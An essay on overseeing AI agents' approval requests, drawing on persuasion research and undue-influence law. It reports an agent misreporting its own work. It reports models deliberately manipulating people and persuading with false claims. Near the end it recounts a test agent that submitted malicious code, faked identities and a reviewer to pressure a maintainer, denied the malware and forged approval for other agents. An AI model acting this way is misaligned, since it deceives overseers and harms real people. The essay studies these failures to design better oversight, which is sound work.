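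If an agent writes the summary of its request that the overseer reads, an attacker who has misled the agent could also mislead the overseer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, describe a Google DeepMind warning about attacks that present harmless-looking summaries to reviewers inclined to trust the machine. They also cite Anthropic research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the reasoning behind its answer.

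An agent can also give a false account without any attacker. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants had an agent add a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart. One participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

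A separate record can be wrong too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the researchers tested their monitoring software on 120 actions that broke a user's restrictions. It flagged 107, missed 7, and reported insufficient evidence for the other 6. It caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with a complete record, but 51 of 80 when parts of the record were missing.

The monitor also did much worse when it lacked the user's own restriction to compare against. It caught 30 of the 80 cumulative violations, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. General warnings about "sensitive" actions are therefore a poor substitute for what the user said. This supports the second part of the *Montgomery* test, which concerns what matters to the particular person.

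The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. One agent then did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence, with a statement of what is missing. This seems a better use of an overseer's time than having her reconstruct a file's history from a log.

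### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at a large technology company, each with 12 employees. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common error, made six times, was to estimate the youth price after failing to find it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

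The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants correctly judged 39 per cent of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants' comments suggest a reason for the gap. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but not whether the agent carried out each step properly.

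For the third study, the researchers built a new display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the agent's log and screenshots. Participants correctly judged 77 per cent of answers with the new display and 73 per cent with the old one, not a meaningful difference. They took an average of 230 seconds to catch a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one, though with so few people this could be chance. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

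The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own log, so any error in the log would also appear in the ticks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence, which is another reason to take the facts from an independent record.

In the Ledger experiment, by contrast, volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the Ledger than with the full log. The researchers assumed that the statements volunteers saw were correct, so the results show only how well the Ledger works when its information is right. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice a false statement, and they warn that a confident but mistaken summary could cause the automation bias they want to prevent.

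Participants in the aquarium studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors. An approval request could state the agent's guesses in the same way. With a short note such as "I could not find the youth price, so I estimated it", the three people who missed the estimate would have known what to check.

### Changes after approval

An overseer's approval covers only the action she was asked about, even if she knows all the material facts. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent stopped for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting. Bengio and colleagues describe a framework from the software company LangChain that lets the user approve, edit or reject each action. If the user edits an action, her approval covers the edited version.

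The action can also change after she approves it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends tying the approval to the exact details the reviewer saw, and checking again if they change. Those details have to include the contents of any files. Suppose the user approves sending report.csv when it contains only totals, and the agent then rebuilds the file with the raw rows in it. The command to send the file is still identical. The software could prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes when the contents do, and refusing to send a file that no longer matches.

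Asking again after every trivial change, such as the email leaving at 10.06 instead of 10.05, would bring back approval fatigue. The materiality test is a sensible limit here too. The agent should ask again if a reasonable overseer would be likely to attach significance to the change, or if the agent has reason to think this particular overseer would.

Circumstances can change even if the action doesn't. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa, notes that a change of circumstances can undo a patient's consent unless someone tells her about the change and gets her approval. Suppose the finance manager approves the £48,000 payment on Thursday for release on Friday, and on Friday morning the supplier warns its customers that someone has broken into its email. The payment hasn't changed, but she would want to reconsider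 it.

There seems to be no settled rule on how long an approval for an agent's action should last. A fixed time limit is easy to enforce but fits some actions badly. Permission to restart a server at six in the morning, when nobody is using it, may be out of date by nine, while permission to order a replacement part might be good for a week. The request could state when the approval expires, so that the overseer approves the time limit too.

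She should also be able to withdraw her approval. O'Neill argues that people who know they can change their minds also know that nobody is coercing them, though she admits that a surgeon can't undo the removal of an appendix. Many of an agent's actions can't be undone either, but a deployer can often give the overseer some time to reconsider, such as by holding a payment for an hour or moving files to the trash instead of erasing them. Withdrawing approval doesn't make the agent's earlier actions unauthorised, but it ends the agent's permission to continue.

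### Standing approvals

An overseer can also give a standing approval, which permits a whole class of future actions. Standing approvals can be valid, and they save her attention for requests that need it. Similarly, O'Neill thinks that in medicine, general consent with proper safeguards should cover later research on anonymised data.

Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable. In practice, many people seem to relax them because they are tired of being interrupted. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written rules that skip some approval prompts, and almost all of these users have a rule that allows nearly anything. According to Anthropic, about 5 per cent of active users allow every shell command, and another 43 per cent allow any command that goes through an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever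 code it receives.

Many developers who set a rule allowing an agent to run Python commands probably don't intend to allow everything Python can do. A developer may be thinking of the test script that the agent has run ten times that morning, but Python code can also delete her files or upload them to a stranger's server. If O'Neill is right, agreeing to "run Python" doesn't mean agreeing to all of this, because the developer may not have noticed what the rule implies. The software still applies the rule to every Python command, so it has far more permission on record than she knowingly gave.

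A "don't ask again" button makes a broad approval even easier to give. It appears when the agent has just interrupted someone who wants to get on with her work, which is a bad time to think about a whole class of future commands. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission prompts. The figure doesn't separate the two groups and includes anyone who did either even once, so it doesn't show how many had a broad approval in force.

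When Claude Code's automated check is on, it suspends the rules that would allow arbitrary code to run and keeps the narrower ones. The broad rules apply again if the user switches to another mode. The check never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, so a user who wants one of these has to change modes or run the command herself. This is a reasonable way to handle approvals that people gave without thinking about their scope, but the check has to infer what the user meant to allow, and it has sometimes been wrong.

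A standing approval is easier to understand if it describes effects instead of tools. An approval to "use the banking software" could cover anything from checking a balance to emptying the account. An approval to "pay up to £500 to any supplier we have paid before, until the end of June" lets the manager picture the worst case. She might still overlook that the agent could make two hundred payments of £499, so the approval should also limit the total.

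Standing approvals can also combine in ways nobody considered. The user in the invoice example might have given one approval for reading invoices, another for creating files and a third for emailing the auditor. Each is sensible on its own, but together they would let the agent email the auditor the raw rows without asking the user. To prevent this, the software would need both a record of what went into the file and the user's instruction to send only totals.

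## How far can a language model sway the person deciding?

Suppose the finance manager notices that the supplier's account number is new and asks the agent why. A second later, the agent replies with 300 words about a merger at the supplier's bank, the invoice's due date, the late fee in the contract, and eleven earlier trouble-free payments. She approves the £48,000 payment. The reply may have helped her decide or persuaded her to drop a sensible doubt.

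### Kinds of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation. Coercion works through threats or forceful pressure, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that a person can resist, at least in theory, and it takes two forms. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is a special case of manipulation that gives someone a false belief.

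If the agent quotes the late-fee clause and links to the contract, it is using rational persuasion. If it tells the manager that her colleagues always approve such payments within a minute, it is putting social pressure on her, which is manipulative even if the statement is true. Inventing a five o'clock deadline is deception. Threatening to report her to the finance director for obstruction is coercion.

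El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. The agent's reply to the manager similarly mixes the two. The due date is a good reason to pay soon. The eleven earlier payments are real, but they went to the old account, so they are no evidence that the new one is genuine.

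Their definition of manipulative output depends on how the output is likely to work, so it doesn't require proof that the model intended anything. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), instead describes manipulation as deliberately bypassing a person's capacity to reason. The earlier definition is easier to apply to approvals, because a deployer can inspect a message but can't easily establish what a model intended.

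The later paper also separates the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. On this view, manipulation wrongs a person even if she ignores it or makes a good decision. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm, as when someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy.

### Debaters, canvassers and AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test so far of how persuasive language models are. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

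The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a control conversation on a non-political topic did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

| AI compared with | AI's lead, in percentage points |
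|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 4.2 |

In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average. The researchers also coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their average effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

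The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With those limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, give or take about 1.7 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had worked for the charity from 2016 to 2023 competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The amounts are tiny, but participants were giving up their own money rather than moving a slider.

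When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about elections but much less so about approvals, because an agent can send a payment as soon as the manager approves it.

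### Why more claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive than humans mainly because it could put more information into a conversation. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

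This is good evidence but not proof, because the slowdown changed the length and speed of replies as well as the number of claims, and nobody varied the number of claims by itself.

The researchers also can't tell why extra claims help. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. In the first two cases the finance manager could be responding to reasons, but in the third she is relying on a shortcut, and a long list of bad arguments could sway her just as easily.

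Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

A larger study had already linked persuasion to the amount of information a model provides. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than a point.

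Training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after their initial training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would shift a person's opinion most, and sent only that reply. This raised a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

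The models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims were accurate. When the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, about 70 per cent of claims were accurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product, since telling one model to make things up made it produce more false claims but did not make it more persuasive.

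The selection step resembles the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear, in which developers train agents on past approvals. A developer who rewarded whatever overseers approved might unintentionally get requests that were more persuasive and less accurate. This is only an analogy, because the researchers rewarded changes in political opinion, not approvals.

These findings are compatible with the earlier experiment on approval screens, in which volunteers who saw more facts approved fewer bad requests. Those facts came from a separate record of what the agent had done and included some that counted against the request, whereas a persuader picks its own facts. A deployer could limit the length of the agent's arguments while leaving the independent record in full. The agent might still be very persuasive under that limit, since the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached champion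 debater.

### Do manipulative messages work better?

Akbulut and colleagues give reason to doubt that a deployer could catch harmful influence just by scanning requests for tricks such as false urgency. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a risky investment fund. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques on one group. They gave it the same kind of goal for another group but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read a set of one-sided cards instead.

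In the public policy studies, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers asked for one, compared with 8.8 per cent when they didn't. On most measures, though, the two versions changed about as many minds. The version asked to manipulate was more effective on a few, such as strengthening people's existing investment preferences and reversing their choice of a health supplement.

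Participants were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of comparisons they made. Causation could also run the other way, because a model might appeal to fear after a participant has already resisted.

The AI's influence also varied by subject. It did best against the cards in finance, where participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a bonus on their decision. Both versions of the AI persuaded more people to stake the bonus than the cards did. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which may have made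 them unusually convincing.

A count of manipulative phrases is a poor measure of how far an agent sways its overseers. The count may still be worth having if manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. But a request with no such phrases could be very persuasive and wrong.

### When the overseer argues back

An overseer who doubts a request will often question the agent about it. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes what happened when staff at Boston Consulting Group questioned GPT-4. The staff were analysing a fictitious clothing company and had to recommend one of its brands for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

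When the consultants asked the model to justify its answer or pointed out problems, it tended to defend that answer with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, praised them and promised to be open with them, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

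Reports of the study give different numbers of participants. MIT Sloan gives 72 consultants "who attempted to validate" the model's output, while *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, gives 244. The most likely explanation, inferred from the wording, is that 244 consultants took part and 72 of them challenged the model. If so, fewer than a third tried to check the answer by questioning the model.

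Downes, a commentator on educational technology, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor. These are fair objections. Someone who asks for a justification should expect one, and a model that abandoned its answer at the first challenge would not be useful. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds, so the study is better evidence about how GPT-4 responded than about how well its responses persuaded them.

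It still suggests that questioning the agent is a weak way to check its request. If the manager asks whether the new account is genuine, she learns little from a long, confident yes, because she could have predicted most of it. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which for her means ringing the supplier on a number she already has. They also suggest using a separate model to criticise the output.

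### Assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that whether people stop listening to an assistant that keeps making mistakes depends on whether anyone tells them about the mistakes.

Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

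| Participant's view before the last conversation | Assistant's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Right 4 times out of 4 | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Right 2 times out of 4 | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Wrong every time | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Right 4 times out of 4 | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct | Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

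Without feedback, participants were persuaded as easily by an assistant with a very poor record as by one with a perfect record. They trusted the assistant from the first conversation and became more cautious only when they saw it fail. Even participants who knew that it was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or trying to mislead them.

An AI agent is usually right, so an overseer's position is closest to that of the confident participants whose assistant had been right four times. On the last question, they started with the correct answer and were on average about 95 per cent sure of it. The assistant still talked 67 per cent of them out of it if they had received feedback, and 38 per cent if they hadn't. The groups had only about 50 people each, but the gap suggests that feedback on a mostly reliable assistant can make its rare errors more dangerous. This is another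 reason to use test requests that an overseer should refuse. They would give her some experience of bad requests, provided that someone promptly tells her which ones she missed.

Researchers found that AI assistants were only somewhat more persuasive when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. Across the conversations in which the assistant's record could not distort the comparison, assistants persuaded 81 per cent of the people who disagreed with them when the answer they argued for was true and 71 per cent when it was false. The gap was close to zero for people who were 50 per cent confident and about 17 points for those who were 90 per cent confident. Most of this difference arose because people who were already right were harder to mislead the more confident they were.

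This gives some support to choosing overseers who know the subject. A procurement officer who has dealt with the supplier for years should be harder to persuade than a manager who has never heard of the supplier. But an overseer can be confident for bad reasons, so confidence doesn't show that they know the subject.

### From opinions to approvals

Most of these experiments tested lay people on political opinions, investments in imaginary funds or puzzles. None tested an expert deciding whether to let an agent run a command or make a payment. Several differences suggest the figures would be lower for approvals, and others suggest they might be higher.

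The typical approval prompt is much shorter than a 14-minute conversation, and short messages persuade less. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with an AI moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with one line giving the supposed answer, the share of people persuaded fell from 42 to 17 per cent. The risk is therefore greater when an overseer can chat with the agent about its request than when she sees only a description and two buttons.

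The researchers also told their models to persuade people, and some researchers permitted lying. A company's own agent would not normally have such instructions, but it does have a task to finish, and approval may be the last thing it needs. An attacker who plants instructions in an email could also give the agent a hidden goal much like those in the Google DeepMind studies.

Expertise probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledge narrowed the gap, but this doesn't show that it protected people from either kind of persuader. The consultants had professional training and a reason to be careful, but the study didn't test how a finance manager would do with her own company's accounts.

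A change of 5 or 10 points on an opinion scale also can't be converted into a number of approvals. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 still opposes the policy, while a small shift could be enough for a manager who was already close to approving a request. It is more telling that 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

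Persuasion may hardly matter for many overseers. Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands although the experiment included no arguments for them, and someone who doesn't read a request can't be swayed by its wording. Persuasion is mainly a danger to overseers who read requests, ask questions and sometimes refuse. Deployers who follow the advice to send people fewer and more serious requests will have more overseers like this, and will depend on them more. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to give reviewers a good approval screen and let the agent argue for its bad requests.

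### Will AI become much more persuasive?

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive language models could become, and some have supplied evidence for both sides. Tappin and Hackenburg, who led the 2025 study, also co-wrote an earlier paper that compared short political messages from 24 language models of very different sizes. Bocconi University, where another co-author worked at the time, summarises the result as a reason to doubt that making models bigger will be enough to bring about an "AI persuasion apocalypse".

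The 2025 study did find that larger models were more persuasive in conversation, but only modestly. A model trained with ten times the computing power would gain about 1.6 points, and one with a hundred times the power about 3.2. Training and prompts give more reason to expect stronger persuasion. A change in training had already produced a gain of more than 3.2 points, and the researchers think their method of selecting replies could produce larger gains, because it chose only among replies to one prompt and not between different persuasion strategies.

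There are also reasons to expect a limit. Hackenburg and colleagues mention communication theories according to which people can be persuaded only so far, and they doubt that many people would sit through long, dense political conversations outside a paid study. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, Moody makes a similar point about the 2026 experiments, arguing that people tend to resist changing their views and may rarely give an opposing view 14 minutes of sincere attention.

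If the AI's advantage comes mostly from the number of claims it makes, reading speed may also limit how far it can persuade, because it already replies in under a second and a person can take in only so many claims in 14 minutes. The 2025 study estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points. In the first two experiments of the 2026 study, which included newer models, the average shift was 13.9 points. The studies used different topics and control groups, so they can't establish a trend, but they give no sign of a sudden increase in persuasiveness.

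Much stronger persuasion therefore seems possible but far from certain. The objection about attention is weaker for overseers than for voters, because a voter can close the chat, while an overseer has to read the agent's messages as part of her job and may exchange dozens of them with it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversation as an open question. Nobody knows whether its effects would add up or wear off, so a deployer has little basis for assuming that an overseer who resisted an agent's arguments in her first week will still resist them after a year.

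## When does influence undo an approval?

The law normally holds people to agreements they made after a good sales pitch, but a court can set a transaction aside for undue influence, which means that one person improperly swayed another's will. The court can do this even if the person who agreed was of sound mind, well informed and entitled to sign. Likewise, an overseer with the authority, the capacity and all the material facts could still be improperly influenced into giving an approval that nobody should rely on.

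### Gifts to a sisterhood

The classic English case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood whose rules required members to give up their property, treat their superior's voice as the voice of God, and get her permission before seeking outside advice. Over several years Miss Allcard gave the superior, Miss Skinner, about £7,000 for the sisterhood's work. She left in 1879 and sued six years later to recover what remained of the money.

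Miss Skinner had not kept the money for herself, and the only pressure came from the sisterhood's rules and training. The Court of Appeal still held that Miss Allcard could have reclaimed the remaining money when she left. Lord Justice Cotton described two classes of case. In the first, someone has deliberately used influence to obtain a gift, and the court won't let him profit from his wrongdoing. In the second, the court presumes undue influence because of the relationship between the two people. It steps in to prevent abuse of such relationships, even without proof that the recipient did anything wrong.

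The second class is more useful for AI because it doesn't require proof of what the influencing party intended. Lord Justice Lindley added the limit that courts protect people from being victimised by others but not from their own folly.

Miss Allcard lost anyway, because most of the judges thought she had waited too long. Undue influence makes a transaction voidable, so it stands until the influenced person challenges it. This works badly for AI agents, because many of their actions can't be reversed. A court can order someone to return shares, but it can't restore a database after an agent has erased the only copy. A deployer that wants to use the doctrine therefore has to apply its tests before the agent acts.

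### Trust and a transaction that calls for explanation

The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). In it, the House of Lords decided eight appeals involving wives who had offered the family home as security for debts owed by their husbands or their husbands' companies.

Lord Nicholls explained that the presumption of undue influence is a rule about evidence. Anyone who alleges undue influence has to prove it. But if she shows that she trusted the other person with her financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for explanation, the court may infer undue influence unless the other side produces evidence against it. The law assumes that one party has influence over the other in some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, but not between husband and wife.

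Both parts are necessary. If trust were enough, a patient could challenge her doctor's ordinary fees. Lord Nicholls also thought a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts doesn't usually call for explanation, since she often has good reasons to support the business.

Suppose a retired teacher has let her bank's AI agent handle her bills for two years. It has made no mistakes, and she has stopped checking. It then asks her to approve moving £60,000, nearly all her savings, into a fund that earns the bank a high fee. She trusts the agent with her money, and the transfer calls for explanation, so by analogy the bank should have to show that she made up her own mind. It would not have to show this for a gas bill, because she would trust the agent just as much but the payment would not call for explanation.

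A deployer can recognise the second part fairly easily by looking for requests that are unusually large or that benefit the deployer. Trust is harder to observe, because an overseer who has approved the last 500 requests without opening the details may trust the agent completely or may just be tired.

### Who is the bank?

The wives in *Etridge* complained about their husbands, but they were trying to stop the banks from taking their homes. A bank could lose its security if it was "put on inquiry", meaning that it knew enough to be wary, and didn't take reasonable steps. Lord Nicholls set a low threshold. A bank is on inquiry whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if it has no reason to suspect that particular husband. The same rule applies whenever the relationship between the guarantor and the borrower is not commercial. But a bank that lends to a couple jointly is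 on inquiry only if it knows that the loan is really for the husband's purposes.

In an approval request, the agent corresponds to the husband who exerts the influence, the overseer to the wife, and the deployer to the lender that relies on the wife's signature. On this analogy, a deployer couldn't defend an approval just by saying it didn't know the agent had pressured the overseer. If the deployer knows that this type of request carries a risk of undue influence, it should take precautions every time.

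The comparison favors deployers too much in one respect. Unlike a bank dealing with a customer's husband, a deployer chooses the agent, gives it instructions and usually profits from what it does. The retired teacher's bank is therefore more like a lender that sent its own salesman to her home. An outsider, such as a supplier who accepts a payment in good faith, has a better claim to be treated as an innocent lender.

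The comparison also fits private users better than employees. The wives risked their own homes, whereas the finance manager who approved the £48,000 payment risked her employer's money. If the agent improperly swayed her, the company is in the position of both the lender and the victim. She needs protection from blame, and the company's customers need assurance that nobody will cite her approval as proof of oversight.

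It is also unclear whether the doctrine can cover a machine. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, write that these services raise concerns about undue influence because they use data about people to personalise their help. They also point out that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans, and that AI is not sentient. This seems to be a bigger obstacle in Cotton's first class, where the court has to find that somebody behaved wrongly, than in the second, where it could look at how much the user trusted the service and what the company behind it gained.

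Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI, but the Act doesn't apply in the UK. In *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, the legal scholar Stefano Faraoni therefore asks whether contracts that people sign under such manipulation are valid there. His book *Contract Law and Computational Manipulation* examines the same problem in English and Italian law. In an earlier article, Faraoni (2023) argued that algorithmic manipulation differs from any persuasion that humans can exercise. His doctoral thesis, *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (2024), attributes this difference to AI's ability to find connections in users' data that humans can't see, and to use them to affect decisions without the users' awareness.

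If Faraoni is right, *Etridge* could miss the worst cases, because someone who doesn't notice the influence may not be able to point to any relationship of trust. But in the large British study of political persuasion, personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. That study involved open conversation, though, and doesn't rule out subtler methods, such as choosing the moment when a particular person is most likely to click.

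### Seven signs of overpersuasion

American courts have a more practical list of the signs of improper pressure, which comes from the Californian case *Odorizzi v Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police had arrested a schoolteacher for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He said he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. According to him, they said that they had his interests at heart, that he should resign immediately, and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. He said they also warned him that if he refused, the district would dismiss him and publicise the case. He resigned. A court later dismissed the charges, but the district would not take him back.

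The appeal court ruled that the teacher could pursue his claim of undue influence, without deciding whether his account was true. It looked for an unusually susceptible person and another who applied excessive pressure, and called the result "overpersuasion". The court listed seven signs of overpersuasion. One alone proves little, but several together may show that the persuasion was excessive.

In July 2026, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get a real person to approve malicious code. The agent was taking a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, and had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It then created fake identities to press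 the project's maintainer into approving the code.

Willison reproduces some details from AISI's technical paper. The agent emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. When an outsider publicly warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it. The agent then used a second account to say it had reviewed the code and seen no malware, and used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes between the posts so that the second would look uncoordinated. The agent also left a forged message for other AI agents saying the change already had approval. A human maintainer refused to approve the change.

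The table compares the teacher's account with what the maintainer faced.

| Sign of overpersuasion | The teacher | The maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | He had just been through an arrest and 40 hours without sleep | No clear sign |
| Unusual place | His apartment | Partly: GitHub is the normal place, but the agent also sent emails and files |
| Insistence on finishing at once | He had to resign immediately | Weak: the agent called its code ready to merge |
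| Extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay | Dismissal and publicity | Weak: the agent presented the code as a fix for a crash |
| Several persuaders against one person | Two senior officials | Yes, though one agent controlled the accounts |
| No adviser for the weaker party | He was alone | No: an outsider gave a public warning |
| Claims that there is no time for advice | The officials told him so | No: the agent supplied a fake reviewer |

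Only one of the seven signs is clearly present. A court would probably treat the agent's conduct as attempted fraud. The maintainer refused, so there was no approval to set aside. Nothing suggests the maintainer was especially susceptible.

The signs on the list are meant to detect people who isolate their target, but this agent tried to surround the maintainer with false support. To appear as five persuaders, an agent may need only four more accounts, whereas a human would have to recruit four other people. The sixth sign is meant to detect the absence of an independent adviser, but an agent can fake one. Approval software should therefore establish who is behind each endorsement before showing it to the overseer, and should count all accounts controlled by one agent as a single endorser.

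By contrast, many ordinary approval prompts show several of these signs without any overpersuasion. They arrive at any hour, hold up the work until someone answers, and reach one person who has no adviser. An agent that asks a developer at midnight to let it install a package isn't overpersuading her if she set it to work at 11.30. The signs are more useful for spotting a change, such as when an agent that normally waits for answers suddenly insists on one within five minutes.

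### The test conditions

AISI had made the incident easier in several ways. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that it could measure what the models could do. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, or specifically told them to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty task prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

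AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which came from nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It cautions that it saw few events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. The public can't use the models in the configurations it tested. AISI was also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

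In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied that last question for AISI. They took the agent's working notes from just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, even with far fewer additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

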